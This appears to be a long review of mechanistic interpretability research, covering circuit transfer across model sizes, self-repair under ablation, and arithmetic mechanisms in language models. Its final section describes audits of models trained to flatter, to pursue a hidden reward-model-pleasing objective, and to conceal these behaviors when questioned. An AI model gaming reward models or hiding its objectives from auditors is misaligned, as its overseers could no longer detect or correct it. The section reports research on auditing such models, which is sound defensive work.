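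The researchers worked out the IOI algorithm in the 160-million-parameter model and tested each step in the larger ones. In every model, the expected types of attention head accounted for more than 70% of the last step's effect on the answer. The earlier steps generally scored above 50%. Heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed stable.

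Larger models used more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. Of the models that learned IOI, only the smallest lacked heads that detect duplicate names. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of repeated words, help the Pythia models find the right name but hinder GPT-2 small. So a method that correctly identifies a head's type in one model could still be wrong about what that type of head contributes in another.

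All Pythia models share an architecture and training data, which could explain much of this similarity. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can learn, and they acknowledge that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. Their results are good evidence that simple circuits persist within one model family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but they don't show whether the same is true of abilities that only much larger models have.

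### Experts and generated reasoning

Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Massive activations occur in these models too. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured one of 7,100 in Mixtral 8x7B, against a median of 0.3. Overwriting an activation in such a model can also change which experts process the token, so an ablation may switch whole components on or off. This cannot happen in Tracr or InterpBench networks.

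Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each new token depends on the text so far. The Chinchilla and Pythia studies explain how a model predicts a single token. If a reasoning model writes "17 + 25 = 42" and later repeats 42 as its final answer, a circuit for that answer token might show only how the model copies the number, not how it did the addition many tokens earlier.

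## Why do ablations mislead when other components compensate?

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. A researcher ablates the head, but the logit falls by only 0.6, because later components now contribute 1.4 more than before. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it as the gap between the change they observe and the change they would expect from the head's own output:

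$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$$

DE is the direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to the answer's logit without any help from later components.

At least two mechanisms can produce these numbers. A later component could be a backup that starts to contribute when the head is removed, or it could always cancel part of what the head writes.

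| Case | Head | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Counterweight, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measured drop is 0.6 whether the later component is a backup or a counterweight. If it is a backup, the head supplies the full 2.0 in normal operation, and ablation greatly understates its role. If it is a counterweight, the head's net contribution is 0.6, and the direct effect overstates it.

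Ablation can also mislead when no component changes its behavior. If two components each compute the answer and the network needs only one of them, ablating either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but ablating both removes the answer. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so it would discard whichever component it tested first and keep the other, which is now essential.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

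Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

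They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work without any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

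McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less after the ablation. The model therefore showed both patterns from the table.

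In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the opening example. The compensation was also close to proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. This relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

### Single heads on ordinary text

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla study removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on up to a million tokens of general text per model. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

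Later components partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Some of it comes from LayerNorm, the normalization step before the model computes its logits. This step divides the final vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, which lowers the factor to $S'$ and so enlarges everything that remains:

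$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other head or MLP layer has changed its output.

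Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another, and they treat it only as a rough indication. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, LayerNorm's scaling factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the ablation replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when it replaced the output with zero.

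Another part of the compensation comes from anti-erasure, in which some neurons in the last MLP layer oppose what an earlier head writes, and oppose it less when that head is ablated. Although the last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary between prompts, so researchers cannot simply ablate a fixed list of them too. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

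Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to circuit analysis. In their view, researchers only need to know whether a component matters, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would stand out even if ablation showed only a fraction of their true effect. This argument is reasonable for typical text, where repair is incomplete, but less reassuring for narrow tasks such as IOI, where ablating all three name movers had almost no effect.

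### Compensation as a fixed opposing weight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that every case of self-repair has the same explanation. They think the compensating components were already opposing the ablated signal, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing.

They asked four models to judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons (the "core") carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set the core's activation to a chosen dose $\lambda$:

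$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 inserts the partner's value, as an ordinary interchange intervention would.

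At each dose, they measured how much a later component $r$ supports the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma_r$ is its fixed coupling to the core. A negative $\gamma_r$ makes the component a counterweight, and a positive one makes it a relay that passes the core's signal on.

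One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma has $\text{own}_r = -0.33$ and $\gamma_r = -0.73$ on true statements. By the fitted line, it contributes −1.06 when the core is intact, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. The neuron pushes against whatever verdict the core favors, and the same slope fits the whole range. Someone who tested only the two extremes would instead see it switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it.

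Conventional ablations also correspond to doses, but the researcher doesn't choose them. Suppose the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model further toward "false" than the false statement would. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. Replacing activations with their averages causes similar trouble. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, this gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs. Uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

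Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, each a single neuron or a direction in the output weights of a head or MLP layer. They fitted the lines to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at ½ and −½.

| Model | Directions tested | Slope reliably nonzero | Counterweights | Relays | R² on held-out doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
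| Gemma-2-9B-it | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

The paper's abstract describes 68 of the 81 directions as following the law, which slightly overstates the result. That number comes from a test of whether the slope differs from zero, which a curved or noisy response can pass. When the fit uses one intercept per direction, the line explains less than 10% of the variation for two of the 68. The researchers also chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components.

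The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear. A quadratic curve predicted the same points with about a sixth of the misfit. Still, a smooth response is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the core's signal falls below some threshold. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer applies.

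Ahmad and colleagues also tested the account on GPT-2's IOI circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads from the circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of the ten follow the law, and all seven are counterweights, including five backup name movers. The strongest counterweight by far is a "negative name mover", a head that lowers the score of the name the model is about to predict. Its slope is −0.89, while the slopes of the five backup name movers are between −0.02 and −0.13.

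This suggests that the name "backup heads" is misleading, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, but here the third could still respond and was one of the seven counterweights. The control is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers refitted the lines without the measurement at dose 1, one head the core cannot influence passed the test and two it can influence failed.

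Estimates of how much compensation normalization explains also differ. Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both could be right, because removing a head's output often shortens the final vector, but moving a neuron toward another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and that they don't know whether their account extends to other tasks, especially generating longer text. They also did not test whole layers. Counterweights would produce the near-proportional compensation seen in Chinchilla, but nobody has varied the dose there. The evidence that counterweights are a common cause of self-repair is stronger than the evidence that they are the only cause.

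### Why trained testbeds lack compensation

InterpBench's training method discourages both backups and counterweights. It penalizes a network if its output differs from the prescribed algorithm's after an activation swap inside the circuit, or if a swap outside the circuit changes its output.

Suppose a network should output 3 for one input and 6 for another. If the circuit component receives its value from the second input during a run on the first, the correct output under the algorithm is 6. A backup outside the circuit that restored the 3 would cause an error, so training would remove it.

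Plain interchange training can leave in place a component outside the circuit that cancels part of the circuit's output. Suppose the circuit component writes 10 on one input and 20 on another, and the compensating component cancels 70% of it, giving 10 − 7 = 3 and 20 − 14 = 6. When training swaps the circuit component's 10 for 20, the compensating component changes from −7 to −14, and the output is 6, as prescribed. But when training swaps only the compensating component's activation, the output becomes 10 − 14 = −4 instead of 3. The strictness loss penalizes this error, so strict training discourages such components.

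InterpBench's IOI circuit also leaves out compensation, because Gupta and colleagues used a simplified version with no backup or negative name movers. This may partly explain why swapping a single circuit component changes the answer far more often in their network than in GPT-2 small.

Two heads in the same layer of the IOI network could still do the same job, because training swaps all of a layer's heads together and so doesn't penalize redundancy between them.

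Compensation will rarely affect a circuit-finding method that scores components one at a time on these networks. We therefore can't infer from good performance there whether the method would find a head whose loss other components compensate for. Compensation does not explain every difference between testbeds and language models, though. Exact edge patching did worst on MIB's known circuit, where compensation should be rare, and best on GPT-2 small, where researchers first found it.

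Testbed builders could include compensation by prescribing an algorithm in which a dedicated component backs up or counteracts another. Training would then reward compensation, which it now removes. Researchers could measure how often each method finds the compensating component.

### What the remedies cost

Ablating several components together exposes redundancy that single ablations miss, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLP layers, which form about 13.5 million pairs.

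Sampling a few combinations takes less compute than testing them all, but it can make a circuit look more complete than it is. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two still performed similarly. Only a greedy search, which chose heads to remove one by one to make the difference as large as possible, found sets that produced large gaps. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

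Graded interventions can distinguish a gradual response from a switch, but they require more work. Researchers need matched pairs of inputs and must already know which component to vary. They must also measure every later component at every dose. For Llama alone, 532 pairs, 20 directions and eight doses make about 85,000 combinations.

Rushing and Nanda suggest simpler precautions, such as avoiding zero ablation and holding the normalization factor fixed. They also recommend path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen paths and leaves its other effects unchanged. In the opening example, patching only the direct path to the output would recover the full 2.0. This measures what the head writes, but not how much the model would lose without it, because later components cannot respond to the change.

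Sometimes researchers need to combine joint and graded interventions. In the IOI test, one of the two negative name movers had a curved response that a straight line fitted poorly (R² = 0.41). Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the core affected this head mostly through the other negative name mover. When they varied the other head's dose along with the core's, the response became nearly straight (R² = 0.97) and its slope almost quadrupled. They knew which head to add because earlier researchers had mapped the circuit by hand, which nobody has done for most behaviors of larger models.

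## Do language models run the clean algorithms found in toy networks?

Arithmetic is one of the few abilities whose mechanisms researchers have studied in both toy networks and pretrained language models, so we can use it to test directly whether the findings transfer. Language models have periodic number features similar to those in toy networks, but nobody has found a single clean algorithm that accounts for their answers.

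### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network places each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers $a$ and $b$ then amounts to adding their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The network only holds the cosines and sines of these angles, but its attention and MLP layers can combine them with the identity

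$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. The logit of each possible answer $c$ is then roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the circles, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

The main network used five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°, so their angles add to 210.3°, which is the angle of 37. The identity gives the cosine of that angle as (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864.

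One circle would leave very little margin for error. On circle 14, the wrong answers 29 and 45 are 3.2° away from 37, so they score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But on circle 35 they are 172° away and score −0.99. Adding the scores from the two circles with equal weights gives 2 for 37 and about 0.01 for 29 and 45.

Ablations support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network considerably worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%, so the five circles are necessary and sufficient. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks.

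### Equally accurate networks with different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention makes possible. A network with constant attention weights learned a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

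The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and both midpoints lie toward 3 o'clock. The sum 7 + 11 also makes 6 on a clock, but its midpoint lies on the opposite side, toward 9. All pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on this one line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

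This weakness shows up in the logits:

$$Q_{abc} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The Pizza formula's first factor, which the Clock formula lacks, shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

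In the Pizza network, each circle handles some sums poorly, and the other circles compensate. The network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. So even a toy network can rely on several mechanisms that are each insufficient alone.

Both algorithms start by representing numbers as points on a circle, so researchers cannot tell which one a network uses just by finding a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks nevertheless share one abstract algorithm. Whether two networks work the same way therefore depends partly on how abstractly researchers describe them, and the same problem arises with language models.

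### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied ordinary arithmetic prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the middle and later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

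Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those results. Others respond to an even operand or to a particular remainder. When the answer to a subtraction is 158, several such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule.

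They then switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still support the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The ablations are better evidence for the rules than the faithfulness score of 0.96 is. That score shows where the calculation happens, but a circuit that includes most of the MLP layers could just as well implement the clock algorithm. The score also compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so it can be close to 1 even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

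The rules do not explain the model's mistakes very well. Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, and their total support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99. They model the activation for a number $a$ as

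$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\right]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and the others go around in circles, so the numbers trace out a kind of spiral.

On the period-10 circle, 37 + 25 becomes 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 turns, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the period-100 circle, it becomes 0.37 + 0.25 = 0.62 of a turn, the position of 62.

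In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last position in the text. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test the first step, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with a different first number and inserted the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix therefore keeps most of the information about the number that the model needs.

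The evidence for the clock itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the clock might be one of several methods. That step matters because more than one algorithm can turn two circular inputs into a circular output, as the Pizza networks show. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

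### Months and weekdays

Questions like "What month is six months after August?" are a fairer test of the toy algorithm, because they involve modular addition with a period of 12. Language models also arrange months in a circle. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

Interchange interventions took the part of the activation that holds the result in a months prompt and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the sum, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never output a month. Two prompts with the answer March could produce different numbers, 3 and 15, which a circle with period 12 would represent as the same point. Even for prompts that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation produced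 the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

Just 28 neurons in layer 18 take part in addition, whether of months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. They form groups with different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle for the resulting month or weekday is only reliably detectable at the last position from layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

This is consistent with the earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that changing a weekday's position on its circle changes the answer, because the circle can represent the input without being where the addition takes place. Feucht and colleagues also steered the model's answers by changing the periodic features directly, but they had to scale the features up tenfold, which they take as a sign that the features may not fully determine the answer.

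### Adding digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that models compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer separately. For each position, they selected the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguish the digits being added there. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from another sum. In one example, the correct answer to 347 + 231 is 578, but the model answers 573 when the units neurons' activations are replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773.

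For addition, the intervention produced the intended mix of digits at these rates:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

The effect is clearly weakest in the largest model, and it falls to 7.5% for tens in subtraction. These figures are close to best-case because the researchers report the best of seven selection thresholds for each circuit.

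The digit circuits also include many neurons. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the addition circuits. The main experiments exclude sums with carries, the only case in which one digit of the answer depends on the digits to its right, but Baeumel and colleagues ran a supplementary test with carries and concluded that the same mechanisms apply.

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that linear probes on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B could read the carries almost perfectly by layer 19, but the individual digits of the answer only after about layer 28. That seems late for a digit-by-digit calculation, since Baeumel and colleagues could change single digits by intervening in layers 15 to 24. But a probe shows only when information becomes easy to read, and the model may use it earlier in a less readable form.

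### From symbols to words and code

Nikankin and colleagues tested only symbolic prompts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for heuristic neurons in symbolic sums, word problems and Python code, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The overlap in important neurons across the three formats was greatest when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 per layer nearly restored the full model's performance, as long as all attention heads and the earlier layers stayed intact.

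Naganna and colleagues also examined problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures mostly come from the circuit's activation state.

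The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The successful run uses the same numbers as the failed run, and many of the copied neurons directly promote its answer. Copying them may insert a finished answer into the failed run without correcting whatever went wrong earlier. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the formats share an output stage than that they share a calculation.

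The shared neurons' roles also change somewhat between formats. In Llama 3 8B, 30.6% of them matched exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, although the figure for addition was 53.9%. Many neurons match several families, so partial agreement was higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between two formats.

### How much do the accounts disagree?

| Account | Models | Prompts | Neurons |
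|---|---|---|---|
| Many rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Four operations | About 200 per layer |
| Helix and clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of numbers up to 99 | 4,587 in GPT-J (1%) |
| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit sums and differences, mostly without carries | About 60% per layer in Llama 3 8B |
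| Shared base-10 addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Sums, months, weekdays, hours | 28 in one layer |

The choice of model explains little of the disagreement, because the rules account and the clock account both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Differences in prompts probably don't explain much either, because many of the important neurons in the Llama models are the same across prompt formats.

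The role of tokenization is less clear. Most of these models encode a number like 347 as one token. Gemma 2 9B splits it into three, and Baeumel and colleagues found digit circuits in that model too, so that result does not require one-token numbers. But a model like Gemma must generate the 5 of 578 before the other digits, which changes the task. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both warn that their accounts may not apply to such models.

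Much of the disagreement comes from describing models at different levels, and the descriptions could all be correct. If a neuron fires whenever a sum ends in 4, for example, Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a rule about remainders, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the period-10 circle, and Baeumel and colleagues could assign it to the units circuit.

The neuron counts that Naganna and colleagues report fit this overlap. For symbolic addition in Llama 3 8B, 808 of the shared neurons matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 matched a remainder, and 387 matched a range. Digit circuits or short-period circles would produce digit patterns and remainders, while ranges track the answer's approximate size. Anthropic's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku also show separate paths for the approximate size and the last digit.

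Several partial mechanisms working together therefore fit the evidence better than one clock or a collection of unrelated rules. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are good evidence that different tasks share at least part of the calculation. But nobody has shown that these neurons are sufficient to produce the model's answers, whereas the five circles are sufficient in the toy network.

### Periodic features without the algorithm

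Periodic number features transfer from toy networks to language models, but their presence doesn't show that language models run the same algorithms. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to number tokens) of every language model they examined. The same peaks appear in simple word embeddings that predate transformers, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. The training text alone can therefore produce the peaks, without any algorithm for addition.

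A peak doesn't even guarantee that a model can use the feature. Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read off a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance despite having a larger period-10 peak. Numbers with the same last digit can create a peak by differing from the rest on average, but still vary so much among themselves that the groups overlap.

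The language models' periods also fit base 10, even for months, whereas the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' toy network have no connection to decimal digits. Expecting the toy algorithm would correctly lead a researcher to look for circles, but would mislead them about which circles matter and what the model does with them.

### Can circuit-finding methods handle partial mechanisms?

InterpBench and MIB's known circuit can't show how well an interpretability method handles this kind of arithmetic. Their answer keys label each component as inside or outside a single circuit, which the model uses on every input. In a language model, a neuron may matter only for some sums and may belong to several mechanisms.

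Circuit-finding methods usually average a component's effect over many prompts, which can hide neurons that matter on only a few of them. Suppose neuron A adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit when the sum ends in 3 and nothing otherwise, while neuron B adds 0.2 on every prompt. If a tenth of the sums end in 3, A's average effect is 0.1, so B ranks higher, even though A adds five times as much as B on the sums that end in 3.

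Naganna and colleagues initially rank neurons by average effect plus one standard deviation. In this example, A would score 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and B would still score 0.2, so the order would reverse. If every circuit component in a testbed network mattered equally on every input, the two methods would give the same ranking, and the testbed could not show which one is better for arithmetic in a language model.

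Pizza networks could provide a more demanding test. They are small enough to analyze fully, and each of their circles is a partial mechanism that fails on known sums. Researchers could score a method on whether it finds each circle, separates it from the others and identifies the sums that circle gets wrong. The ground truth would come from analysis after training, so it would be less certain than that of a compiled program, but it would describe the kind of mechanism that language models seem to have.

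## What do audits of large models with planted behaviors show?

Researchers can fine-tune a behavior into a large language model, train the model to hide it, and test whether a method helps an auditor (a person or another language model) find it. They can do this even though they don't know exactly how such a model adds two numbers.

Researchers know which behavior was planted in the model but not which circuit produces it, so an audit can test whether an auditor detects the behavior but not whether they recover the circuit. An auditor can detect the behavior without looking inside the model, so researchers compare white-box tools, which read or change activations, with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box tool may also help without identifying the mechanism. For example, an SAE feature labeled "AI regulation" could give an auditor the right idea even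 if the planted behavior doesn't depend on that feature.

### Planting a behavior and hiding it

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and planted each behavior in two ways.

Transcript distillation trains the model on example conversations. To plant flattery, the researchers had another model play a flattering PRISM-4 and trained Llama on 3,000 of the resulting conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on texts about the behavior. For each behavior, the researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown that behavior. A model trained on documents that describe PRISM-4 as flattering people will flatter them when told that it is PRISM-4.

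Many of these models readily confessed when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to extract confessions and a language model to rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. They then trained models to conceal their behaviors in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Models trained with KTO confessed less than those trained with SFT. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than models trained on transcripts.

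Fine-tuning can also plant a behavior by accident. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs wrongly rewarded the model for writing the user's next message. In a test of the worst-affected model, 66.3% of responses contained an invented user message. An auditor who correctly reported this behavior would have been marked wrong, because it was not the behavior planted on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all their experiments.

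### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to get high scores from reward models, which evaluate a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) summarizes how the model got this objective. Training began with synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The model therefore had dozens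 of odd habits with a single cause, which the teams had to find.

Three of the four teams succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model, so this comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from interpretability and how much from reading the data.

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced them with a language model that had the same kinds of tools. This agent found the planted objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had also used this game to develop the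 agent, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

In this game, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that the SAEs may essentially have been a complicated way to search the training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an alternative that doesn't need the training data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Without access to the training data, agents with this tool identified the objective in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.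 SAEs trained on generic text again didn't help.

This result is more encouraging for interpretability than the original game, because the agents couldn't simply find the incriminating documents. But the researchers applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer turned up references to individual biases but not to reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but favors tools that produce such evidence.

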